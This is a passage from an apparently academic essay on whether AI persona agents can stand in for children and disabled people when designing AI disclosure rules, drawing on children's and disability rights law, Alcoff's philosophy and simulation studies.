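Laura Lundy, a scholar of children's rights, thought that teachers and officials were reducing Article 12 to a slogan. In *'Voice' is not enough* (2007), she argued that phrases such as "pupil voice" understate the legal obligation. Her alternative has four elements:

- **Space:** adults give children a safe and inclusive opportunity to express a view, and invite them to use it.
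- **Voice:** children get whatever help they need to express the view.
- **Audience:** somebody with responsibility for the decision listens.
- **Influence:** that person takes the view seriously and acts on it where appropriate.

According to the European Union's *The Lundy model of child participation* (2024), the elements run in chronological order, and the Irish government endorsed the model in its national strategy on children's participation for 2015 to 2020. Molloy compares Lundy's model with an older scheme, Roger Hart's ladder of participation, which ranks projects from manipulation, decoration and tokenism at the bottom up to decisions that children initiate and share with adults. The ladder helps an evaluator judge how fully children participated in a project. Lundy's model is more useful for planning a project, because each element is something the planner can arrange.

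According to Molloy's presentation of Lundy's account, a child has the right to express a view even if it isn't mature. Maturity matters later, when someone decides how much weight to give the view. Lundy also warned that adults can easily appear to consult children and then ignore what they say. For example, if a head teacher doesn't respond to a school council, the council has space and voice but lacks influence, and may also lack an audience.

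Molloy applied the model to 124 recommendations that the Committee made to African states between 2009 and 2022. He found that the Committee often asked for "training" or "awareness-raising" without specifying what people should learn, and seldom connected the places where children speak with the people who decide. If the treaty's monitoring body finds the model's later elements hard to specify, a technology company inexperienced in children's rights is unlikely to get them right without deliberate effort.

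### Why a simulated child falls short

Suppose a developer asks a persona agent to speak as a nine-year-old in a deliberation about disclosure, then changes the rule in response to what it says. The table compares this with a real hearing.

| Element | Hearing real nine-year-olds | Using a simulated participant |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Organizers invite children, who may decline | Nobody invites a child |
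| Voice | Children express their own views after an explanation | A model produces words that a child might use |
| Audience | The people who write the rule listen to the children | The same people read the model's words |
| Influence | They weigh the children's views and explain the result to them | They may change the rule, but no child receives an explanation |

Article 12 gives actual children the right to express their views, choose whether to speak and receive an explanation. The simulation does not satisfy it because no child does any of these things, even though the simulated words reach the people in charge and may change the rule. Ordinary tokenism has the opposite fault, since it gives children space and voice but no audience or influence.

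This conclusion would hold even if a model could predict exactly what the nine-year-old would say, because the child would still not have been asked. Similarly, if an election office perfectly predicted every adult's vote instead of holding the election, no adult would have had the chance to vote.

The Committee gives several reasons for hearing children. One is that their views may add relevant perspectives and experience. A defender of simulation could appeal to this reason, because an accurate prediction would provide these too. But the Committee also regards the child as a subject of rights and describes participation as a way of developing the child's personality and capacities. A child gains neither recognition nor practice from a conversation between models. The feedback step also improves decisions in a way that prediction does not, because children can point out a mistake only if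 they know about the simulation and hear the outcome.

The provision for representatives is another possible defence of persona agents, but a lawyer who speaks for a child passes on what that particular child has said, and the child, or where necessary an appropriate authority, chooses how the child will be heard. An agent that generates the opinions of a typical nine-year-old doesn't represent any particular child. The defence would be stronger for an agent that a real child had briefed. The child could tell it about the bullying, check and correct a summary of what it planned to say, and later learn how the other participants had answered. Such an agent would be closer to an interpreter than to a simulated participant, though a human representative would still have to make sure that it passed the child's views on correctly.

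### Duties of states and companies

The CRC binds states, not companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the United States, where both are based, has signed the treaty but never ratified it. A company that consulted only simulated children would therefore not breach Article 12, but a government that has ratified the CRC would breach it by doing the same when drafting a law on chatbots.

States do have duties concerning what companies do. In November 2025 the Committee, UNICEF (the UN children's agency), the International Telecommunication Union and other bodies published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child*. It calls on states to protect children against violations by businesses and to make clear that they expect businesses to respect children's rights. It also calls on companies to carry out regular audits and assess how their systems affect those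 rights, in line with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are not a treaty. It separately recommends that a diverse group of children take part in the design, development, deployment and review of AI models. Deciding what values a model should follow is part of that process.

The *Joint Statement* also treats the use of children's data to train language models without consent as a form of commercial exploitation. By that standard, a developer would need consent before turning nine-year-olds' conversations with a chatbot into a persona agent. The statement leaves consent for collecting children's data to parents or other caregivers, so here too parents could block a study of what children keep from them.

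UNICEF advises companies as well as governments on AI and children. It issued a draft of its guidance in 2020, a second version in 2021 and a third in 2025. The current version, *Guidance on AI and children*, contains ten requirements, including safety, privacy, transparency and "inclusion of and for children", and adds material on AI companions. UNICEF drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries, an expert advisory group and consultations with governments, civil society and academics.

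Companies are still unsure how to involve children. In July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, UNICEF held a workshop for 27 experts, including representatives of 14 businesses. UNICEF's *From principles to practice* (2026) reports that participants saw that children's voices were important but did not know when to consult children, whether to involve them in testing or what safeguards to use. They also wondered whether "caregiver engagement or synthetic data" could reduce the risks.

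Those alternatives are close to two of the three arrangements, a guardian's proxy and a simulated participant. They are reasonable for some kinds of testing, and a company should use invented conversations to check whether a chatbot gives children dangerous answers before it lets any child use it. But invented conversations are a poor way to find out what children think, because they contain only what their makers already believed about children, or what the model that wrote them had learned about children.

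### What hearing real children has involved

The most detailed example comes from Scotland, where the charity Children's Parliament worked with the Scottish AI Alliance and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The charity's *Exploring Children's Rights and AI* (2023) describes the project's first stage, which involved 87 children aged 7 to 11 from schools in Edinburgh, Glasgow, Shetland and Stirling.

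Each school had a day of workshops on children's rights and the basics of AI in September or October 2022. The organizers then chose 13 children as "Investigators", favoring those who were enthusiastic and those who might benefit educationally or socially. The Investigators joined six 90-minute online calls. Between calls, their classes completed activity packs called Missions, and the Investigators reported their classmates' views. In March 2023 the 13 met for three days and presented the results at the Scottish AI Summit, which brought together more than 400 AI professionals.

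The preparation mattered because the children knew little about AI at the start. Of the 78 who answered an early survey, only 11 were confident that they knew what AI was and what it did in their lives, and one ten-year-old thought the school bell was probably AI. In a later exercise, the children designed an imaginary system to predict what playground equipment a school would need. One wanted it to identify disabled children who needed different equipment, "so it is fair". A ten-year-old Investigator raised privacy without being prompted about carers or chatbots, saying that once you put information into a system, "you can't get it back".

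Scottish AI Alliance's *Children's Rights and AI Project Reaches Major Milestone* reports on the next stage, in which children aged 8 to 12 drew up 12 Calls to Action on how to protect children's rights as AI develops. One group, in Glasgow, discussed companies that collect data about how people use apps and websites. According to Children's Parliament, more than half were unsure whether they were happy with this and a quarter were unhappy. The others said it depended on the data, for instance whether it included a username or a real name. The children understood the consequences of typing in a password or date of birth better than the consequences of data being collected in the background. Children consulted on disclosure will therefore probably give firmer answers about a chatbot that repeats what a child typed than about one that draws conclusions from months of behaviour.

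The Turing Institute ran a separate study of generative AI with funding from the LEGO Group. *What Does Generative AI Mean for the Children in Our Classrooms?* (Davies, 2025) describes surveys of more than 1,700 children, parents, carers and teachers, and workshops for children aged 9 to 11 in Scottish schools. The surveys included 750 children aged 8 to 12, as Tes reports, and 22% of them had used generative AI. Children with additional learning needs reported much more use of it "for communication and connection". They would have a particular stake in a disclosure rule, because they may be telling a chatbot things they find hard to tell other people.

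TechFinitive's *Children are using AI* quotes researchers as saying that some children decided not to use generative AI after learning how much energy and water it consumes. This is modest evidence that children of primary-school age can revise a view in response to reasons. Some of them may have been following their friends, but the evidence comes from children dealing with a question about AI, not from a memory test.

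The Turing Institute and Queen Mary University of London held the Children's AI Summit on 4 February 2025. *The Children's AI Summit* (Smith, 2025) reports that around 150 children from across the UK attended, while Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary University host world's first Children's AI summit* reports over 100, aged 8 to 18. Participants helped refine ideas that children had submitted beforehand into a Children's Manifesto for the Future of AI. DIGIT's *What Do Children Want for the Future of AI?* reports that better education about AI was one of the manifesto's main requests. The organizers took the manifesto to the AI Action Summit in Paris the following week.

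These projects gave children space and voice, and gave some of them an audience, but their influence is less clear. In its final report, Children's Parliament (2026) describes interest from Finland, Australia and Costa Rica, a mention at the Paris summit and teaching packs that are now reaching schools across Scotland. The packs help meet the children's wish to learn more about AI, but they do not change how any chatbot behaves. Most people in the audiences at both summits also had no obligation to respond to the children's proposals. Feedback in the Committee's sense would have required somebody responsible for a particular decision to tell the children what became of each proposal.

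National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute calls for more focus on how children use AI* reports the Turing Institute's conclusion that children are the group least represented in decisions about developing, using and regulating AI.

### Simulation as a supplement

The best defense of simulation is that it could supplement a hearing, though it cannot replace one. A widely used AI system's values could affect billions of people, including children in every country, and no organizer can speak to all of them. Even in Scotland, 13 children spoke for 87. Simulated children could extend a small consultation to more ages, languages and situations, and a developer could consult them again each time the draft changed.

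When a decision affects too many people to hear them all, the usual answer is to hear a sample, as the exercises with about 1,000 adults did. Researchers can reach even larger samples of children, so the number of children affected is a weaker reason not to hear them than it may seem. LSE's *New report underlines how AI is already a major part of childhood* (2026) describes a study in which EU Kids Online, a research network, surveyed more than 25,000 children in 17 European countries and interviewed 244 young people aged 13 to 17. The study was about how children use generative AI, and no developer had promised to act on the answers, but it shows that a large sample of children is feasible, at least in Europe.

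A better argument for simulation is that it can spare children repetition. A disclosure rule may need dozens of drafts, and no group of nine-year-olds should have to review them all. A developer could test each draft with simulated children, look for situations in which it seems to go wrong, and take the few hardest cases to real children. Simulation could also reduce the need to question children about abuse, in keeping with the Committee's warning about repeated interviews. In both uses, simulation helps adults prepare better questions for real children to answer.

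The opening stage of the Scottish project took about ten months, whereas a developer can produce a simulated debate in an afternoon. Even if simulation is given only this limited role, a company with a convincing transcript and a release date will be tempted to skip consulting real children. To guard against this, it could commit in advance to a real consultation, let the children add their own questions and publish what it changed as a result.

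The 13 Investigators also gathered opinions from their classmates, who could tell them if they had got something wrong. A simulated child has no classmates to correct it. A 10-year-old pupil in Edinburgh pointed out a weakness of any model trained on old data. When shown a system that made decisions about children using information from their earlier years, the child said "it needs to gather information from now [too]!" Children's Parliament recorded the remark in a project about AI in general, but it is equally good advice for developers when their simulated nine-year-olds disagree with real ones.

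## Disability advocacy and the objection to speaking for others

The CRC gives every child who can form a view the right to express it. The disability movement's best-known demand, "Nothing about us without us", applies to groups as well as individuals. Nobody should decide a policy for a group of people without the full and direct participation of its members. A simulated deliberation in which persona agents filled every seat meant for disabled people would break this rule, even if it produced a policy that disabled people liked.

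### Where the slogan came from

"Nothing about us without us" was a political motto in Poland by 1505, when a constitutional law moved governing authority from the monarch to parliament. The English version spread among disability activists in the 1990s. James Charlton heard it from two South African activists, Michael Masutha and William Rowland, who had heard an Eastern European activist use it at an international conference. Charlton made it the title of a 1998 book on disability rights. David Werner gave the same title to a book that year about developing technology for, by and with disabled people. Activists were therefore applying the slogan to design long before anyone proposed simulating the people concerned.

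The slogan is a response to a history of other people speaking for disabled people. The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which monitors the CRPD, says in *General comment No. 7 (2018) on the participation of persons with disabilities* that before the treaty came into force, decision makers dismissed disabled people's views in favour of those of third parties. Disabled people and their organizations, however, played a decisive part in drafting the CRPD.

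As a slogan, the demand does not specify how many disabled people must take part, at what stage, or with how much influence. A developer could invite one blind software engineer to the last meeting before a release and claim to have complied.

### The duty to consult

Article 4(3) of the CRPD makes the slogan a legal duty. States must "closely consult with and actively involve" disabled people, including disabled children, through their representative organizations when making decisions on issues relating to disabled people.

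The disability committee counts a group as an organization *of* disabled people only if disabled people lead, direct and govern it and make up a clear majority of its members. Organizations *for* disabled people provide services to them or advocate on their behalf. The committee separates the two because a service provider may put its own purposes ahead of disabled people's rights. For example, a company that runs care homes might want an AI aid to report everything to its managers, to protect the company from complaints of neglect, while residents might want to keep some things from the staff. The European Network on Independent Living (ENIL) considers the general comment significant partly because it clarifies which groups may call themselves organizations of persons with disabilities.

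The duty covers any measure that may directly or indirectly affect disabled people's rights, including general laws. If someone disputes whether a measure has such an effect, the public authority must prove that the measure would not affect disabled people disproportionately. This test is much broader than the one for children, for whom the drafters of the CRC intended no general political mandate. Even if most users have no disability, a government writing rules on what AI companies may disclose would have to consult disabled people unless it could show that the rules would not disproportionately affect people such as the woman with dementia.

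Consultation must begin early and take place before the authority approves the measure. The authority must give priority to the views of disabled people's organizations on issues that directly concern disabled people, and must explain in an understandable format how it considered those views. A government may still decide against the organizations it consults if it has taken their views seriously and gives its reasons. The committee also describes participation as a right that applies immediately, regardless of the available budget, so a state could not justify a simulation by arguing that it was cheaper.

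Like the CRC, the CRPD binds states, not AI companies. But a state could not meet its duty under Article 4(3) by relying on persona agents, because a persona agent has no disabled members and nobody can vote it out. The disability-rights advocate in Zohny's ventilator debate spoke for disabled people, though none of them had chosen it or could replace it. The committee says that even an umbrella organization, a coalition of disabled people's groups, cannot represent individual disabled people, because it often lacks detailed knowledge of their backgrounds. A persona written from general knowledge about disability also lacks this knowledge, and it has no member organizations to consult.

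The man with profound cognitive impairment is the hardest case for the committee's position that all disabled people, whatever their impairment, can participate effectively and fully. With enough support, this may be true of many people whom others have assumed cannot participate, and it is a good presumption for an organizer to start from, but it is difficult to accept for him. The committee wants organizations to represent people who need high levels of support, but somebody in the organization would have to speak for him. He would have no say in what they said, even though the organization's members would be disabled themselves.

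### Alcoff's argument

The philosopher Linda Martín Alcoff examined this practice in her 1991 essay "The Problem of Speaking for Others". Her examples concern race, gender and political power. In one, Anne Cameron, a white Canadian author, wrote stories about the lives of Indigenous women in the first person, as if she were Indigenous. At a book fair in Montreal in 1988, a group of Indigenous writers asked her to make room for them, and she agreed. In another, President George H. W. Bush announced in 1989 that the people of Panama wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, gone, and then planned an invasion.

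Alcoff's case against speaking for others has four main premises:

1. A speaker's social position affects the meaning and truth of what they say, and nobody can step outside their own position.
2. Position also affects how listeners receive a claim, because it can give a speaker authority or take it away.
3. When privileged people speak for less privileged people, the result in many cases has been to increase or reinforce the oppression of the people they speak for.
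4. To represent someone is to interpret them. A speaker does not simply discover another person's true self and report it.

The premise about truth has a weak and a strong reading. Alcoff's argument depends only on the weak one, that a speaker's position affects what they notice, which questions they ask and which words they choose. For example, a night-shift manager and a resident could describe the same monitoring system accurately and still disagree about whether it is a safeguard or an intrusion. The strong reading is that whether a claim is true depends on who makes it. This is implausible for many of the facts that matter here, since the man is either in pain or not, whoever reports it.

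The premise about harm is a claim about what has often happened, so it supports caution rather than a ban. It also applies to speakers who mean well. The Indigenous writers objected that Cameron's books worked against what Indigenous women needed, but they never questioned her intentions.

Some feminists had concluded that people should speak only for themselves, or only for groups they belong to. Alcoff doubts that either policy solves the problem. Limiting people to their own groups leaves unclear where a group ends and whether, for example, a white woman can speak for all women. Alcoff, who is Panamanian American, belongs to several groups whose claims conflict. Speaking only for oneself may mean abandoning a responsibility to oppose other people's oppression. Few of her readers would want to stop Rigoberta Menchú from speaking for the Indigenous people of Guatemala.

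Her third example is a retreat from speaking for others. A well-known theorist, invited to lecture on the politics of postmodernism, announced that as a white man he did not feel qualified to speak for feminist and postcolonial perspectives. He gave a talk on architecture instead, which disappointed an audience that included many white women and members of oppressed minorities. A designer who left disabled people out of a simulation because "we cannot speak for them" would be making the same mistake, since the simulation would still produce a rule that applied to them.

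A more promising answer is for people to authorize someone to speak for them, as Alcoff did when she asked her partner to speak for her in the delivery room, and as voters do when they elect politicians. Alcoff regards authorization as only a partial solution. It helps the woman with dementia, who on a good day can name somebody she trusts, and it could help the nine-year-old, but the infant and the man with profound cognitive impairment cannot authorize anybody.

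Alcoff also argues that speaking *for* people and speaking *about* them are hard to separate. Speaking for a group involves describing its situation, and a person who describes that situation may end up speaking in the group's place. The objection therefore applies to all three arrangements, including the one that gives the man no seat and asks the other participants to weigh his interests. Those participants would still have to describe what his life is like and what is good for him, and their descriptions would also be interpretations from a distance. The objection is most visible with a persona agent, because the agent uses the word "I".

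### Questions for a developer who writes a persona

Diversity Reading List's *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, a guide for philosophy teachers, notes that Alcoff proposes four kinds of questioning for anyone about to speak for others, rather than one final answer. These cover the speaker's motives, the effect of position and context, the speaker's accountability, and the likely consequences for the people represented. Suppose a developer is writing a persona file to represent the man with profound cognitive impairment in a deliberation about what AI aids may tell care staff. The file might begin: "I live in residential care. I do not speak. I do not want everyone to know when I am upset."

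Alcoff wants speakers to check whether their urge to speak comes from a desire for mastery or domination. Developers are unlikely to recognize themselves in this description, but a persona agent is easier to control than a disabled person. It is always available, accepts whatever question the developer asks and never publicly denounces the process. Developers could test their motives by deciding beforehand what they would do if a disabled people's organization objected to the persona. If they would run the simulation unchanged, control is at least part of its appeal.

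Words also change their meaning in a new setting. The sentence about not wanting everyone to know may have started as a support worker's observation that the man calms down sooner when fewer people crowd around him. In a persona file it becomes a preference about information. After the agent has argued from it for three rounds, it may have become a principle of medical privacy. A careful developer would keep the original observation in the file and note who made it and when, so that other participants could question the interpretation.

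Accountability means staying open to criticism from the people represented. The man cannot read the transcript or object to it, so somebody else has to be able to. Otherwise, only the people who made a mistake could notice it. The developer could publish the persona file, invite disabled people's organizations and people who know residents like him to challenge it, and promise to correct or withdraw it if they find it false.

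The last question is about effects. Alcoff points out that a description can harm people who never hear it, because other people act on it. If the persona argues persuasively for privacy, the developers may restrict what the aid reports, and a resident whom a care worker has hurt may be worse off. If it argues for full disclosure, staff on every shift may receive a record of the resident's distress, including the person causing it. The developer should consider both outcomes before running the simulation and find out afterwards what effects the rule had in real care homes.

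These questions are useful, but a developer can answer all of them sincerely and still misrepresent the man. The questions set no standard for how good the answers must be. They work best when someone outside the company asks them and has the power to stop the simulation.

### How a persona comes to represent a group

A persona may come to represent a group even if its developer meant it only as a way to generate arguments. Wendy Salkin, in *Speaking for Others*, studies informal political representatives, people who speak for a group without having been elected or formally selected. Someone can become one through "audience conferral", when an audience treats them as speaking for the group. Townsend and Lupin describe a more troubling case, in which an audience takes someone for a group's spokesperson although neither the group nor that person agrees. The mistake can persist even when the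 person keeps denying the role.

Salkin writes about human beings, but the same thing could happen with a persona agent. If a product team reads a transcript with a speaker labelled "disabled resident" and reports that disabled residents favour privacy, the team has treated the agent as those residents' representative. A disclaimer at the top of the transcript may do little to prevent this. A more accurate label, such as "arguments for privacy, drafted by the design team", would help. It would also make the agent less persuasive, which is appropriate because the agent's authority came from the "disabled resident" label.

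According to Stanford University, Salkin also identifies four kinds of argument for giving groups representatives who resemble them, which concern knowledge, credibility, self-determination and crowding out. The knowledge argument is that somebody who shares a relevant characteristic with a group is likely to know more about its members. A persona agent gains no such knowledge from an instruction to speak as a disabled person, and separate evidence shows that language models misportray some groups. Crowding out is a concern when a deliberation has a fixed number of seats, because an agent may occupy a seat that an organization of disabled people would have asked for.

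### Self-advocates and parents

Disabled people and their families disagree about who may represent people who cannot speak for themselves, and how closely a representative must resemble them. The disagreement is between self-advocates (disabled people who speak publicly on their own behalf, including many autistic adults) and parents of people with severe autism or profound impairments.

The disability committee gives self-advocacy organizations and family organizations different roles. It considers self-advocacy organizations, which often represent people with intellectual disabilities, fundamental to political participation. It adds that many countries refuse these groups legal status because the law denies their members' legal capacity. The committee says family organizations can be "pivotal" for people with intellectual disabilities or dementia and for disabled children, and that states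 should consult them where those people want their families' support. Their role is to help disabled people express themselves and take control of their own lives.

That compromise works for the woman with dementia, who can say whether she wants her daughter involved, but not for the man with profound cognitive impairment, who cannot express whether he wants his family's support. The committee's condition for including families therefore cannot settle the case in which families and self-advocates disagree most.

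The strongest reason to let self-advocates represent disabled people who cannot speak is that both groups have experienced how other people treat disability. An autistic adult who grew up with professionals discussing her in the third person may see at once why constant reports to staff could be humiliating. Even devoted parents cannot learn this in the same way. Self-advocates also usually have less of a personal stake in the disclosure rule than a parent who would receive the reports. If self-advocates are not allowed to represent people who cannot speak, families and professionals will probably do so instead, which is the situation the slogan was meant to end.

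Parents can reply that people with the same diagnosis may live very different lives. *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* (2023), a philosophy article on people with significant cognitive disabilities, points out that writing a memoir takes abilities many people with cognitive disabilities lack, so it is uncertain whether memoirists' experience resembles that of people who could never write one. The same doubt applies to self-advocates who can argue in a public meeting. A self-advocate who has never met a particular man also doesn't know what it means when he tenses.

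The philosopher Eva Kittay's work on disability and justice gives a further reason to doubt that the ability to speak up should decide whose claims count. She criticized John Rawls for describing citizens as people who contribute through paid work or by raising children. A theory that limits justice to give and take among such citizens will leave out people with significant disabilities. A parent could make the same complaint about a debate that gives influence only to those who can take part.

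The case for close carers as representatives also rests on what they know. Somebody who has fed, washed and dressed the man for 20 years may recognize a change in his breathing that a doctor would miss. The carer learned this by trying things thousands of times and seeing how he reacted. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, which is a serious problem for anyone writing a persona file.

*Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* identifies two weaknesses in relying on such knowledge. People find it difficult to separate what a vulnerable person they love wants from what seems obviously good for that person. Vulnerable people also often tell those closest to them what they think those people want to hear. Khorasanee and Carter give a similar reason for not letting carers act as voting aides. The man has no words with which to tell carers what they want to hear, but the first weakness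 is more dangerous for him because he can never tell a carer that they have confused what he wants with what is good for him.

Carers therefore have the better claim to interpret a particular person's reactions, while self-advocates have the better claim to criticize institutions and the assumptions behind a general rule. A disclosure rule for AI aids depends on evidence from both. In a deliberation, a carer could report what the man does and in what circumstances, and self-advocates could question the carer's conclusions about who should be told. Anyone who would benefit from a particular rule should have to declare that interest. The disability committee wants states to have ways of exposing conflicts of interest among representatives, including those from disabled people's own organizations.

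Even with this division of work, the carer and the self-advocates may still disagree about what the man's reactions imply. A designer who cannot resolve that disagreement should record it, because merging both views into one persona would hide it from the people who write the rule.

### The support that taking part requires

Many disabled people whom organizers leave out could take part with help. The disability committee gives a long list of what states should provide:

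- information in plain language, Easy Read (short sentences designed for people with intellectual disabilities) and pictograms
- meeting assistants and support persons for people with intellectual disabilities, including self-advocates
- sign language interpreters, captions and alternative communication systems
- money for travel and other expenses
- realistic deadlines, since many disabled people's organizations depend on volunteers
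- somebody whose job is to follow up on attendance and notice which groups are missing

Little of this is technically difficult, and a developer could adopt most of it for a public-input exercise. Anthropic's participants voted on short statements, which an organizer could translate into Easy Read and discuss with each participant while a support person is present. Someone responsible for noticing missing groups would probably have asked why neither Anthropic nor the PRISM researchers recorded disability. For disabled children, the committee suggests meetings, or open invitations to write essays about their experiences, which organizers can summarize and use directly in a decision. Children who cannot write would need to contribute through drawings or recorded conversations instead.

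Finding out what somebody thinks is harder than providing the materials. *Citizenship, Ability, and Contribution* explains why researchers cannot always "just ask them". Some people with significant cognitive disabilities find abstract questions hard, and many of them have had few chances to practise answering them. Others have good reason to refuse because researchers have treated them as objects of study. People with these disabilities also communicate in many different ways, so a researcher may need an interpreter, who can influence the answer.

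Independent facilitators in Ontario, Canada, specialize in this problem. They help adults with significant cognitive disabilities make important choices about their lives. A facilitator gets to know the client, helps them work out what matters to them, and tries to separate the client's goals from those of relatives and carers. Facilitators also try to limit their own influence. For a study by Klausen that the article draws on, researchers interviewed 11 facilitators between June and September 2016 about what their clients meant by "full citizenship".

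Nearly all the facilitators rejected the suggestion that their work aimed to make people independent, because it implied that people without disabilities are independent. They emphasized relationships in which people depend on one another and each has something to offer. None thought a person had to take part in the economy to be a full citizen. They also did not count being included as a token member, or out of pity, as full citizenship.

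The study has the weakness Alcoff would predict. It is about what disabled people want, but its interviewees were the professionals who work with them. The article acknowledges this, and adds that the facilitators' clients may be unusual because few people have had a facilitator and those who have one chose the service. Eleven interviews in one province cannot show what people with cognitive disabilities generally want, but they do provide a working method that a developer could copy. Someone independent of the family and the company could visit the woman with dementia several times, on good days and bad, and ask what she would want her companion to tell her daughter.

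The article defines a contribution as something a person chooses to do because they know somebody else values it. By this definition, the woman contributes if she answers the visitor's questions knowing that the designers want her opinion, but not if the company predicts the same answers from her old emails, because then she hasn't chosen to do anything.

The definition is demanding and appears to exclude the man, whose reactions may teach his carers a great deal without his choosing to do so. The article responds that society should presume that people can contribute, and that it owes everyone some kinds of justice whether or not they do. For a developer, the presumption means trying to involve a person before deciding that somebody else must speak for them. Someone the man trusts could introduce the AI aid gradually and switch it off if he shows distress. Like the infant with the monitor,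 he would then have some influence over the device but none over the disclosure rule.

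## Children and disabled people as simulated participants

A designer could take a few minutes to write a persona agent that gives a nine-year-old's side of the disclosure question. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on adult South Koreans and includes the prompts, so the method is easy to adapt. It is much harder to find information about real children to check the agent against.

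### Building a simulated nine-year-old

Simulating a participant starts with a profile. Jang and colleagues gave each agent an age, sex, region, level of education, occupation, household and short life story, all taken from a set of fictional Koreans that the chip maker NVIDIA generated from official statistics. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas Dataset for locale* describes an extended version that contains only people aged 19 and over, with fields for income, marital status and military service. NVIDIA's American set also contains only adults. For a nine-year-old, a designer could take the household and region from a census. The life story is harder, because the disclosure question depends on details such as whether the child trusts a teacher and what happened the last time a parent complained. Only individual children can supply these details, often in confidence, so a designer without their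 consent would have to invent them.

The next step is the prompt, which in the Korean study gives the model the role of a South Korean citizen with a specified profile. A prompt for simulating a child would also have to limit what the agent knows, because a language model can explain how companies store chat logs, while the children in the Scottish consultation knew little about AI at the start. That consultation gives designers some idea of what primary-school pupils understand, but it covered only a small group in one country.

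Before any discussion, the agent privately chooses between two plainly worded positions, which appear in random order with no neutral option. For disclosure, one position might be that a chatbot should tell a parent or teacher whenever a child reports being hurt, and the other that it should ask the child's permission first. To check the agent's answer, a researcher would need to give many real nine-year-olds the same choice, but the large surveys of children and AI have mostly asked how children use it. The closest evidence is the Glasgow children's mixed feelings about data collection, but they were discussing apps and websites, not things told in confidence. A forced choice also removes the option of declining to answer, which the right to be heard protects for real children.

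Six agents then talk for three rounds. In each round, every agent reads the whole transcript and adds two to four sentences. Checking this step would require recordings of nine-year-olds discussing privacy with the kinds of people the other five agents represent, because a child may say less, or agree sooner, in front of adults. Researchers have CHILDES, a collection of conversations between children and their caregivers, but it shows how children talk at home, not how they argue about a rule.

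After each round, the agent answers the private question again with the transcript in its prompt, and its last answer shows whether it has changed sides. Researchers can compare the result with real people's answers only if somebody surveyed those people before and after a discussion, as the organizers of deliberative polls do with adults. No such poll of primary-school children about disclosure appears to exist. If the agent moved from "tell nobody" to "tell a counsellor", nobody could say whether real nine-year-olds would have done the same.

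### How the method performs with adults

Benchmarks do exist for adults. Jang and colleagues put eight policy questions to 640 personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region. The questions came from two national surveys, one on the environment (3,008 respondents) and one on the low birth rate (2,800 respondents). They ran the personas on six models, and most of the detailed results come from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol.

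On one question, 61% of the Koreans surveyed preferred promoting flexible work for parents over raising the cap on parental-leave benefits, compared with 100% of the GPT-6-sol personas. Across all eight questions, these personas' results differed from the survey results by an average of 31 percentage points. The averages for the other five models ranged from 23 to 31.

The GPT-6-sol personas also failed to show which groups favour a policy more than others, which could have been useful even with the wrong overall level of support. In 110 comparisons between groups, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times, reversed it 51 times and tied 10 times, which is no better than chance. They did no better when the real difference was larger than five points. Personas also varied much less than real people. When Jang and colleagues used the original environmental questionnaire, two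 personas with the same sex, age group, education and region picked the identical pair of answers 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

GPT-6-sol's average error was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, but the full life story didn't reduce it further, leaving it at 31. This is discouraging for anyone building a simulated child, because the designer would put the bullying and the parent's complaint in the life story.

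The discussions looked better than the survey answers. Each room began with three agents on each side, and 35 to 50% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed position over three rounds. Two other AI models judged the exchanges respectful and increasingly responsive to earlier points. Jang and colleagues then repeated the exercise as "sealed monologues", in which each agent saw only its own earlier contributions. Across the six models, agents changed sides in 41 to 50% of cases in the debates and 39 to 44% in the monologues. For five of the six, the average final position of the rooms was nearly the same in both formats. Hearing others made some difference in individual rooms, mostly on the one question that had divided the personas in the survey.

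A line in the prompt restating the agents' starting position made a far larger difference. Without any reminder of that position, 48% of the GPT-6-sol agents changed sides, but none did when the first-round prompt restated it. A designer could therefore largely determine whether the simulated nine-year-old ends up accepting that a counsellor should be told by including or omitting a sentence such as "You want nobody told."

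Invented people might be a poor basis for simulation, so Jang and colleagues also built 498 agents for each model from the records of real survey respondents. The records came from a 2017 deliberative poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The agents read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six. The table gives the percentage who favoured resuming construction among those who chose a side.

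| | At the start | After the information stage | After the debate | After sealed monologues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | n/a |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

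The real panel favoured resuming construction throughout, while all six models ended with a majority against it. But the models correctly identified which of two groups was more supportive in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where the real difference was more than five points. They did much better here than in the national surveys, perhaps because each record included the person's political party, which is more informative than anything in a nine-year-old's profile.

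Jang and colleagues also used the poll to test directly whether agents respond to one another. They showed each agent the same argument against its position under different labels. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of agents switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own last statement, and 18% when it was labelled as another participant's. In a real deliberation, everyone else would hear the nine-year-old's arguments as another participant's.

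None of the 640 personas was a minor. The youngest age group was 19 to 29, and the birth-rate survey covered only people aged 20 to 49. The 31-point error therefore covers only Korean adults and eight policy questions, and cannot be applied to children. Nine-year-olds may agree with one another more than adults do on some rules, in which case a model that gave every child the same answer could be right by luck. The results about discussion probably carry over better, because they concern how models respond to the contents of a prompt, and there is no obvious reason a younger persona would change that.

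### Learning about a group from outsiders

A likely source of error is that models learn about many groups from what outsiders write about them. *Large language models that replace human participants* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this on four models from 2023, including GPT-4, in studies with 3,200 people. For 16 identity groups in the United States, the researchers collected answers from members of the group, from outsiders speaking about or as members, and from models prompted to answer as a member. They then measured whether the models' answers were closer to the members' or the outsiders'.

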